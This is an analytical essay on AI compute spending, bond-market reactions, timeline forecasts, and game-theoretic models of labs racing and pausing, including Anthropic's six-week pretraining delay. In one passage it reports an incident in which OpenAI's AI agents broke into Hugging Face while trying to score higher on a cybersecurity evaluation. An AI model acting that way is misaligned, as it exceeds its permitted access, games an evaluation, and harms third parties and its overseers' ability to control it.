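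*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US government bond yields changed when new information about AI arrived. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It compares yields 15 or 30 trading days before each release with yields the same number of days after it. To test whether the changes could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

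Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi split the releases using the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce results this extreme about 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Under a stricter test, which shifts the bond data in time, the figures are 3% and 12%.

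Chow and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite response to good news about AI. If that theory is right, the average release lowered the annual growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to expect less growth because AI was advancing faster. Maresca's explanation seems more natural. Andrews and Farboodi also mention that AI profits may go to rich households that save a lot, or may make government debt safer by raising tax revenue. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

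Thirty releases is a small sample, and dropping certain pairs or trios of dates can make the effect statistically insignificant. Dropping any single date changes little, including the release that came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The study is decent evidence that bond investors take large effects from AI seriously. But forecasters can't use it to infer when investors expect those effects, because economists disagree about whether expecting AI should push yields up or down.

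### Progress doesn't depend on the motive

More compute speeds up AI progress because labs can train larger models, run more experiments to find better algorithms, and let finished models work longer on each problem. Labs can also serve more customers, whose payments fund the next round of spending.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training spending has grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 49% a year, which together account for the fivefold growth. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year.

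At the fivefold pace, training compute doubles every 5.2 months. If labs end up with twice as much compute as a forecaster expected, because of a race or a mistake, they reach any given training run roughly five months early. That shift is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, which runs to decades.

### What a fall in spending would do

Chips keep working after companies stop buying more, so a fall in spending slows the growth of compute long before it reduces total compute. The table assumes that compute has been growing at Epoch AI's 2.5-fold pace, that each dollar continues to buy 49% more performance, and that no chips are retired.

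| Spending on new chips next year | Compute added, relative to this year | Growth in total compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up 68%, as the trend requires | 2.5 times | 150% |
| Up 8% | 1.6 times | 97% |
| Unchanged | 1.5 times | 89% |
| Down by half | 0.75 times | 45% |

Bloomberg Intelligence's capex forecast for 2028 roughly matches the second row. The industry would still nearly double its compute that year if chips kept their share of the spending.

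How much would slower growth delay AI? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answer this for the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that labs improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If both kinds of compute grow together, then

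$$\text{growth of time horizon} = c \times \text{growth of compute}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (Growth here is logarithmic, so half of fivefold a year is about 2.2-fold.) If research staff also matter and keep growing at their usual pace, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

A test of the model compared larger and smaller language models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose almost linearly with training compute, as the model requires. The line flattened slightly at the top, and two families provide only limited evidence.

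OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute has growth slowing from about 2028. Under that projection, the formula predicts that a model that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. A model that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it would have on that trend. If returns to compute diminish, as the slight flattening suggests, the delays would be longer.

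A slowdown delays distant milestones much more than near ones. At the old pace, models would take about two and a half years to go from day-long to month-long tasks, and at half the pace they would take five. But if they could already do two-week tasks when the slowdown began, they would reach month-long tasks in 15 months instead of eight. A spending slump in 2028 is therefore little reason for concern to someone who expects transformative AI that year, but someone who expects it in 2040 has to account for the possibility.

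As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, the formula leaves out the possibility that AI systems become good enough at research to improve algorithms quickly without more compute. Progress could then speed up even as spending slows. Anthropic has warned investors that something like this may be close. If it happens, a slump in spending would matter much less after AI took over the research than before.

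Spending could also slow without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors prefer to scale up in steps and see what each step earns before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in a lab's compute also adds about a year to the time between planning and deployment, because labs move from renting chips to building data centres and eventually need new chip factories. On the earlier trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times move that to about 2035.

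Labs can hide such a slowdown for a while by shifting research compute from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training runs use about a tenth of a lab's research compute. If research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, training compute can still grow fivefold a year if its share doubles annually, from 10% to 20%, 40% and then 80%, which leaves only 20% for experiments. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that labs could keep this up for one or two years.

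The slowdown hadn't appeared at OpenAI by 2026. Epoch AI had estimated that the company's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI also forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year. The argument about lead times still makes sense, but the predicted date for when they start to matter was probably too early.

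### Whether money is the limit

In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to hold back frontier compute in the near term, because lenders had backed Anthropic's building programme before its revenue rose sharply. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe their part of the programme as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs through 2028. At that deal's price, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost up to $690 billion, more than twice what the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to raise from bonds in 2026.

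One successful deal doesn't prove that lenders will finance twenty more like it, and credit had tightened by the autumn. Epoch AI's conclusion still looks right for labs with fast-growing revenue and a supplier willing to guarantee their debts, but it looks wrong for smaller builders because expensive credit is already slowing their expansion.

Even if lenders stopped lending tomorrow, much of the compute for the next two years would already be on its way. A crash would also make compute cheaper for whoever survived it. If rents halved, a lab that lost a third of its budget could rent a third more compute than before.

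### Adjusting a forecast

Forecasts of AI often leave out the chance that funding will stop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says its model already assumes slower growth of compute and staff in later years. But its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives dates that assume progress is as fast as technically feasible. One of the forecasters puts a 60% chance on an "automated coder" by January 2030, meaning AI so good that a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Anyone who thinks a funding slump is possible has to adjust the dates separately, and the size of the adjustment should depend on why companies are spending.

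| Explanation | Heavy spending as evidence of early AI | What would end the spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectations | Fairly strong, if the builders have good private information | Models that stop improving, or revenue that comes too late for lenders |
| Options | Weak, since a modest chance of success justifies building | Clear bad news about demand |
| Rivalry | Very weak | A cut by one large builder that lets the others cut too |
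| Mistake | None | Shortage of money |

If expectations explain the spending, a forecaster should move their forecast towards earlier dates and can expect the spending to continue through a few bad quarters. The main danger is that the builders are right about the technology but run out of money while they wait for revenue, as Amodei fears.

If companies are buying options, their spending should only slightly change a forecaster's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Spending would start to fall soon after bad news, but the decline should be gradual, because companies would drop the next stage of investment and keep using what they already had.

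Spending driven by rivalry is harder to predict. It can continue through bad news because no company wants to be the first to stop. But when building is so expensive that each company builds only because it expects the others to, one large cut could lead the rest to cut back too. Cascades are also fragile. In the example with ten firms, all ten rely on two good signals, which two equally reliable public bad signals would cancel. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should barely change the central estimate, but should allow for a sudden stop in spending.

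A forecaster who thinks the spending is a mistake should ignore it as evidence of when transformative AI will arrive, but should still account for the compute it buys, which brings progress forward by a few months while the boom lasts. The slump afterwards could easily delay progress by more than the boom sped it up.

Suppose transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if compute keeps growing quickly, and a 35% chance if spending collapses in 2028. Someone who thinks a collapse has a 10% chance should put the overall chance of arrival by 2035 at 48.5%, and someone who thinks it has a 50% chance should put it at 42.5%. Their estimates for arrival by the end of 2028 should be nearly the same, because most of the data centres that could matter by then are already under construction.

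## Whether racing makes firms accept more danger

A race to build compute could make AI more dangerous, because a company can save time by doing less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gave an early formal model of this. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, so a less skilled team can catch up by taking less care. The less careful the winner has been, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. More teams, and more enmity between them, can raise the danger. Better information about rivals can also raise it, since a team that knows it is only just ahead has more reason to hurry.

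The teams in that model choose once and can't react to one another. Two newer models cover a race already under way, and their results are nearly opposite on whether a bigger danger makes rivals more careful.

### A danger that cancels out

In Tan's model, two players are each ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The players could be companies, though Tan mostly has the United States and China in mind. Deploying costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the AI is safe and worth $V$, and the player who deployed it keeps everything except a share $S$, which goes to the other. If the AI is unsafe, a global disaster costs each player $D$. The leader and the follower can therefore expect

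$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A player would rather lead than follow if $L$ is greater than $F$. The expected harm, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both formulas, because a global disaster hurts the player who waited as much as the one who deployed. It therefore cancels, and a player will deploy to avoid coming second once the prize reaches

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

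The size of the disaster has no effect on this threshold. It does affect the prize at which deploying is worthwhile in itself, which is where $L$ rises above zero:

$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

Tan calls the range between $V_P$ and $V_S$ the "suicide region". A player in this region expects to lose by deploying, but expects to lose more if the other player deploys first. The region widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

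Suppose deploying costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole prize. The table shows how large the prize has to be in each case.

| Reason to deploy | No disaster possible | Disaster costs each player 100 | Disaster costs each player 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To avoid coming second | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deploying is worthwhile in itself | 12.5 | 37.5 | 262.5 |
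| Best for the two players together | 12.5 | 62.5 | 512.5 |

If the prize is worth 25 and a disaster would cost each player 100, the leader loses 10 on average and the follower loses 20. Each player would therefore rather be the one who deploys. (The last row counts the harm to both players but to nobody else. Including the rest of humanity would raise it enormously.)

In Tan's model, the fear of coming second can push a player well below break-even, because the follower can lose a great deal even if it does nothing. Racing stops at break-even in ordinary preemption models, since a follower can always decline to build and lose nothing.

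Tan's model leaves out the value of waiting for information, though Tan presents the model as an extension of real options theory. The thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment and don't include volatility. Tan assumes that more safety research raises $\pi$, but each player takes the current $\pi$ as given when deciding whether to go first.

The pressure gets worse if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%. By its own estimate, deploying first also reduces the expected harm by 5% of $D$, which Tan calls a saviour premium. With $D$ at 100, the player's threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and with $D$ at 200, it falls to zero. A player with these beliefs therefore deploys sooner the more harm it expects a disaster to cause.

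Tan counts Anthropic among the examples. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that the company's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He says the aim is to set an example that competitors have to follow to attract staff and customers. But he accepts that setting an example works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

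Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, won't do much to slow the race, because it mainly raises everyone's estimate of $D$. Something like a test of this prediction came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said he wanted slower progress both because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research.

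So a warning shot did change behaviour, at least briefly. One reason may be that it also lowers people's estimate of $\pi$. If that estimate falls from 80% to 50% in the example, the threshold for deploying rises from 12.5 to 20. The danger would justify a much larger increase, since the prize that makes deploying worthwhile in itself rises from 37.5 to 120.

### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan's first remedy is a liability that only the player who deploys bears. Because it appears in $L$ but not in $F$, it doesn't cancel. If the liability is twice $D$, the leader faces the same total cost as both players together, and the leader's threshold rises to the level that is best for the pair, 62.5 in the example.

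Nobody could collect this money after a real catastrophe, so the player would have to deposit it in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more practical for smaller disasters. The deposit may also be larger than necessary. Under Tan's formula, the player loses 200 only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance, so a penalty of 40 for any uncertified deployment would deter the player just as well.

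The other remedy is to share the prize. Under a "windfall clause", the winner promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The share that the follower needs is

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

This share is 40% in the example with $D$ at 100. At that share, all three thresholds are 62.5, so the suicide region disappears. As $D$ grows, the share approaches a half, where nobody gains by being first. The promise would be difficult to enforce, because Tan assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could break it.

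OpenAI and Anthropic both have substantial revenues, so second place in today's market is already worth a lot. The incentive in Tan's model is therefore much weaker in the commercial race. The model would fit much better if AI that improves AI gave one firm a lead that nobody could close.

### When a rival can see a firm stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger builds up gradually. Two firms improve their technology at the same steady pace, and each can stop at any time but can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as at least one firm is advancing the frontier, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. The hazard rate is the chance of this per year. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have.

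A firm that carries on a little longer gains some growth in profit but risks losing all of it. It should continue as long as

$$g(t_i, t_j) > \lambda(t_i)$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the firm's own technology and its rival's, measured in years of progress, $g$ is the proportional rate at which its own progress raises its profit, and $\lambda$ is the hazard rate. If another year of progress would raise profit by 20%, the firm carries on until the hazard reaches 20% a year. That is a shocking amount of danger to accept, and it follows from the assumption that the firm cares only about its own profit.

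Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm's technology always ends up between two limits:

- **The lower limit** is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, so that $g(t, 0) = \lambda(t)$.
- **The upper limit** is where a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it believed that the rival was about to stop too, so that $g(t, t) = \lambda(t)$.

The upper limit holds because each firm can see what the other does. At that limit, a firm would want to stop if its rival did. Either firm can therefore end the danger by stopping first, and prefers this to carrying on.

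In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a growing market. Each year of progress raises the value of a firm's product by about 10%, and a one-year lead raises its market share from 50% to 55%. The hazard starts at 2% a year and grows by 65% a year.

| Stopping point | Years of progress | Hazard rate when they stop | Chance of disaster by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding agreement between the firms | 3.2 | 10% | 15% |
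| Lower limit under competition | 4.2 | 16% | 25% |
| Upper limit under competition | 4.6 | 20% | 30% |

When the firms are level, each expects advancing to raise its own profit by 20% a year, half from a better product and half from taking its rival's customers. But if both advance, neither takes any customers, and profits grow by only 10% a year. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would therefore stop sooner. Competition makes them accept far more danger than they would choose together, but only up to a limit, and they stop earlier when the technology is more dangerous. If the hazard started at 4%, the upper limit would fall from 4.6 years to 3.2.

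The result changes if the danger continues after both firms have stopped, for instance because nobody can recall models already in use. Stopping then can't remove the existing danger, so a firm considers only how much danger further progress would add. It stops when profit growth $g$ falls to $\lambda'/(r+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the existing hazard, $\lambda'$ is its yearly rise and $r$ is the discount rate. Suppose $r$ is 5%, the hazard is rising by one percentage point a year, and profit is growing at 8%. The firm stops if the existing hazard is 5% but continues if it is 15%, because the higher hazard already makes it less likely to receive future profits, so it has less to lose.

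### Slow news and low trust

The upper limit also depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may keep racing until disaster occurs.

The news would have to travel very slowly, though. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 8% a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit by 2%, the hazard is 10% and the discount rate is 7%. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that racing forever is stable only if the news takes more than about seven years on average. In their own example, which has a much higher hazard, the news takes 15 years. A lab could perhaps hide a training run for months, but is very unlikely to hide one for seven years.

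Low trust is a bigger problem. A firm may fear that its rival will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, both firms race to disaster unless each is at least 59% confident that the other would respond sensibly. In Fudenberg and Koh's more dangerous example, 17% confidence is enough to make stopping first worthwhile, because continuing is so much worse.

Faster news can even do harm when trust is low. In that same example, suppose each firm is only 10% confident in the other:

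- **With a two-year delay,** two sensible firms can both stop at once, though they may also race.
- **With a one-year delay,** they always race.
- **With a six-month delay,** they no longer always race, because stopping first has become worthwhile.

The sooner a firm can learn that its rival has stopped, the less it loses by continuing until it has proof. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow is worthwhile only when the news arrives even faster.

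### Why the models disagree

Tan's result depends on the player expecting its rival to deploy anyway. The table uses Tan's example again, with a prize of 25 and a loss of 100 for each player if there is a disaster.

| | Rival was about to deploy | Rival would have waited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | −10 | −10 |
| Wait | −20 | 0 |

If the rival would have waited, waiting carries no risk of disaster, and deploying is a losing bet. A player should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to deploy. If each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster, deploying loses 190, while waiting loses 200 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't, so the threshold rises to 95%. A bigger disaster therefore deters the players unless each is almost certain that the other will deploy.

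Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already started, so each player must take the other's acceleration as given. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are also in the middle of a race, but one firm can make its rival stop by visibly stopping first. Waiting then reduces the danger, so the danger doesn't cancel out when a firm compares racing with waiting.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) captures both possibilities in a simpler game. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$. A careful country facing an accelerating one wins with probability $x < 1/2$.

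Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 25%. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Shared cost | Its choice | Other country is careful | Other country accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 10 | Be careful | 60 | 30 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| 30 | Be careful | 60 | 10 |

If the other country accelerates, both pay the shared cost whatever this one does. The cost cancels, as in Tan's model, and accelerating is always better by 20. If the other country is careful, the cost counts. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off being careful, whenever

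$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is 20 here. With a shared cost of 30, mutual care becomes stable, but mutual acceleration is also stable, so the countries have to coordinate on the better outcome.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the shared cost is 10, care is stable as long as it earns about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. A small commercial reward for being careful could therefore achieve a lot. (A later RAND paper, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.)

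It is hard to tell which of these games the labs are playing. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei, speaking at Davos in January 2026. Asked about a pause if every competitor knew the others would pause too, Hassabis said "I think so" and Amodei said "I would prefer that." These remarks are consistent with a game in which mutual restraint would be stable, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, in which players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and race anyway.

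### Whether compute bills add to the pressure

None of these models includes a compute bill. Payments that a company owes for data centres whether or not it pauses are not by themselves a reason to avoid a pause, though it might seem that years of such payments would make the company hurry to have something to sell. The payments cancel out when the company compares pausing with continuing, much as the disaster does in Tan's model. A pause costs the company the revenue that it delays or loses.

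The compute bill starts to matter when a lab might be unable to pay it. Suppose a lab owes 100 for this year's compute and its business after this year is worth 400. If the lab releases a new model now, it takes in 120 but has a 10% chance of an accident that destroys the lab. If it tests the model for longer, it takes in only 80.

With 50 in cash, the lab ends up with 430 if it tests and 423 on average if it doesn't, so it tests. If it has no cash and can't borrow, testing leaves it unable to pay the bill, so it does better to release the model untested. The commitment can therefore make a lab reckless when it is short of cash, even though it does no harm when the lab has plenty.

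Anthropic is currently a rich company. If its revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, it would fall about $36 billion a year short of its contracted compute payments after October 2027. The $146.6 billion it can draw on would cover that gap for about four years, not counting staff and other costs. If half its revenue went to competitors with newer models, the money would last less than two years. Long commitments therefore do little to discourage a short pause, but they make a long pause by one company much more dangerous for that company. They discourage a joint pause less, because customers would have no newer model to switch to.

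Compute also has a feature that makes pausing cheaper. A factory that stops developing a product can't usually sell the laboratory's time to its customers, but a lab that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, base a proposal on this. Companies would regularly report how they use their compute, outside auditors would check the reports, and the companies would move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. The authors illustrate this with a made-up lab:

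| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Running safeguards | 4% | 11% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the first category at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year.

The lab in this example would have nearly three times as much compute for its customers. In 2026 most labs could probably sell a good part of it, because compute is scarce. But if every lab did the same, prices would fall, and in a glut there might be no buyers for the extra capacity. The labs with the largest fixed payments would then be under the most pressure to go back to research.

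### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

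The delay came weeks after Anthropic had told investors that it must use its models to build better ones or lose to its rivals. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for that purpose. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Both restrictions allow the plan in Anthropic's prospectus but slow it down, whereas someone who read only the prospectus would expect the company to speed up.

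Large compute commitments clearly didn't prevent the delay. They may even have made it easier, because Anthropic was short of compute for its customers. It spent about $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. If pretraining would have used a tenth of that, a six-week delay frees compute worth nearly $500 million. If the next model would have added $20 billion a year of revenue, the same delay costs about $2.3 billion in sales. The freed compute makes up for only part of this, but the loss is tiny compared with Anthropic's cash. (The 10% and the $20 billion are illustrative guesses.)

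Investors didn't seem to mind either. Anthropic's shares, which were listed by then, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any loss of speed.

Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland's post for the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Both could be right, because a company that pauses alone can lose a good part of its lead while barely slowing the industry.

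The two also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. In Tan's formula for safety research, $\pi = 1 - e^{-k\tau}$, the effect of extra time depends on $k$, which sets how quickly research raises $\pi$, the chance of safe AI. The number of years of research is $\tau$. If $k$ is 1, two years of research give an 86% chance of safe AI, and another six weeks remove 11% of the remaining risk. If $k$ is 0.1, two years give only an 18% chance, and another six weeks remove about 1% of the remaining risk.

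Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to reconcile with a strict winner-take-all race, since a company that believed it was in one would be unlikely to wait without an agreement. The delay fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, but only loosely, because firms in the model stop for good, whereas Anthropic postponed one training run and announced when it expected to begin. If firms can restart, the model's upper limit no longer holds, and the threat to resume can support either an early stop or a longer race.

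Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic had earlier said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show they had slowed down. Anthropic made this much smaller change without either condition. It has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Amodei considers the key step towards making such promises verifiable. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, evaluators could both speed up the news and raise trust, which is better than faster news alone. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

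There are less flattering explanations for the delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. A leader loses less than its competitors if everyone slows down. Outsiders also can't tell whether the training run would have started late anyway. A delay by a lab that was behind and short of money would be much stronger evidence that companies can resist the pressure to race.

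### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety policies make a company's caution depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision.

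The reasoning behind these clauses resembles Tan's cancellation. If a competitor's model has already created the danger, one more unsafe model may add little to it. This is plausible for a disaster that the most advanced system would cause by itself, but less so for misuse, because criminals with several unprotected models to choose from have more chances to find one that does what they want.

A clause like this could also discourage a competitor from dropping its safeguards, since it would gain no lasting advantage if everyone followed. In one version of Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, each country stays careful because carelessness would lead the other to accelerate permanently. But such a threat works only if each side can tell what the other is doing, and the clause lets every company lower its safeguards to match the least careful one. Suppose four labs have such clauses and each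 has a 5% chance a year of dropping an important safeguard for its own reasons. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 19%, and the clauses would then let the others follow.

### What each explanation implies for safety

Rivalry creates the strongest pressure to take shortcuts. A company that builds compute because it fears losing customers or a lasting lead to rivals has the same reason to release models early. It should also be the most willing to slow down if it can see its competitors slowing down. If this fear is the main reason companies are racing, outside inspection and an agreed pace could make a large difference.

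Under the expectations explanation, a company could accept either more danger or less, because expecting trillions of dollars from AI gives it a great deal to gain by arriving early and a great deal to lose in a disaster. Its choice depends on how long it expects a lead to last. A company that expects several labs to share the market gives up little by testing for a few more months. But if it thinks that AI will soon improve itself and leave everyone else behind, those months could seem too long to wait.

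A company that bought compute for its option value should find it easiest to wait. It already values new information, which safety tests provide, and it can use its chips for something else in the meantime. But this is true only if its fixed payments are low enough for it to survive the wait, and many of the long contracts make that harder.

If the spending is a mistake, the danger comes later, when revenue disappoints. Safety teams are then an easy target for cuts because they bring in little money themselves. While money is plentiful, managers who enjoy running a large company have no particular reason to skimp on safety. Managers who copy their competitors might copy good safety practices too, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for.

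Direct evidence for most of this is missing. Tan cites the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024, and the closure of its Superalignment team, as signs that labs were putting speed first. These events may show OpenAI's priorities, but they don't show that compute bills influenced them. Loan terms tied to a model's release date, or records of a release decision that mentioned compute payments, would be far better evidence. The closest term in Anthropic's known contracts is Google's right to defer part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A long pause could trigger that right, but a six-week delay is too short to show whether the risk of losing financing for a time would change Anthropic's decision.
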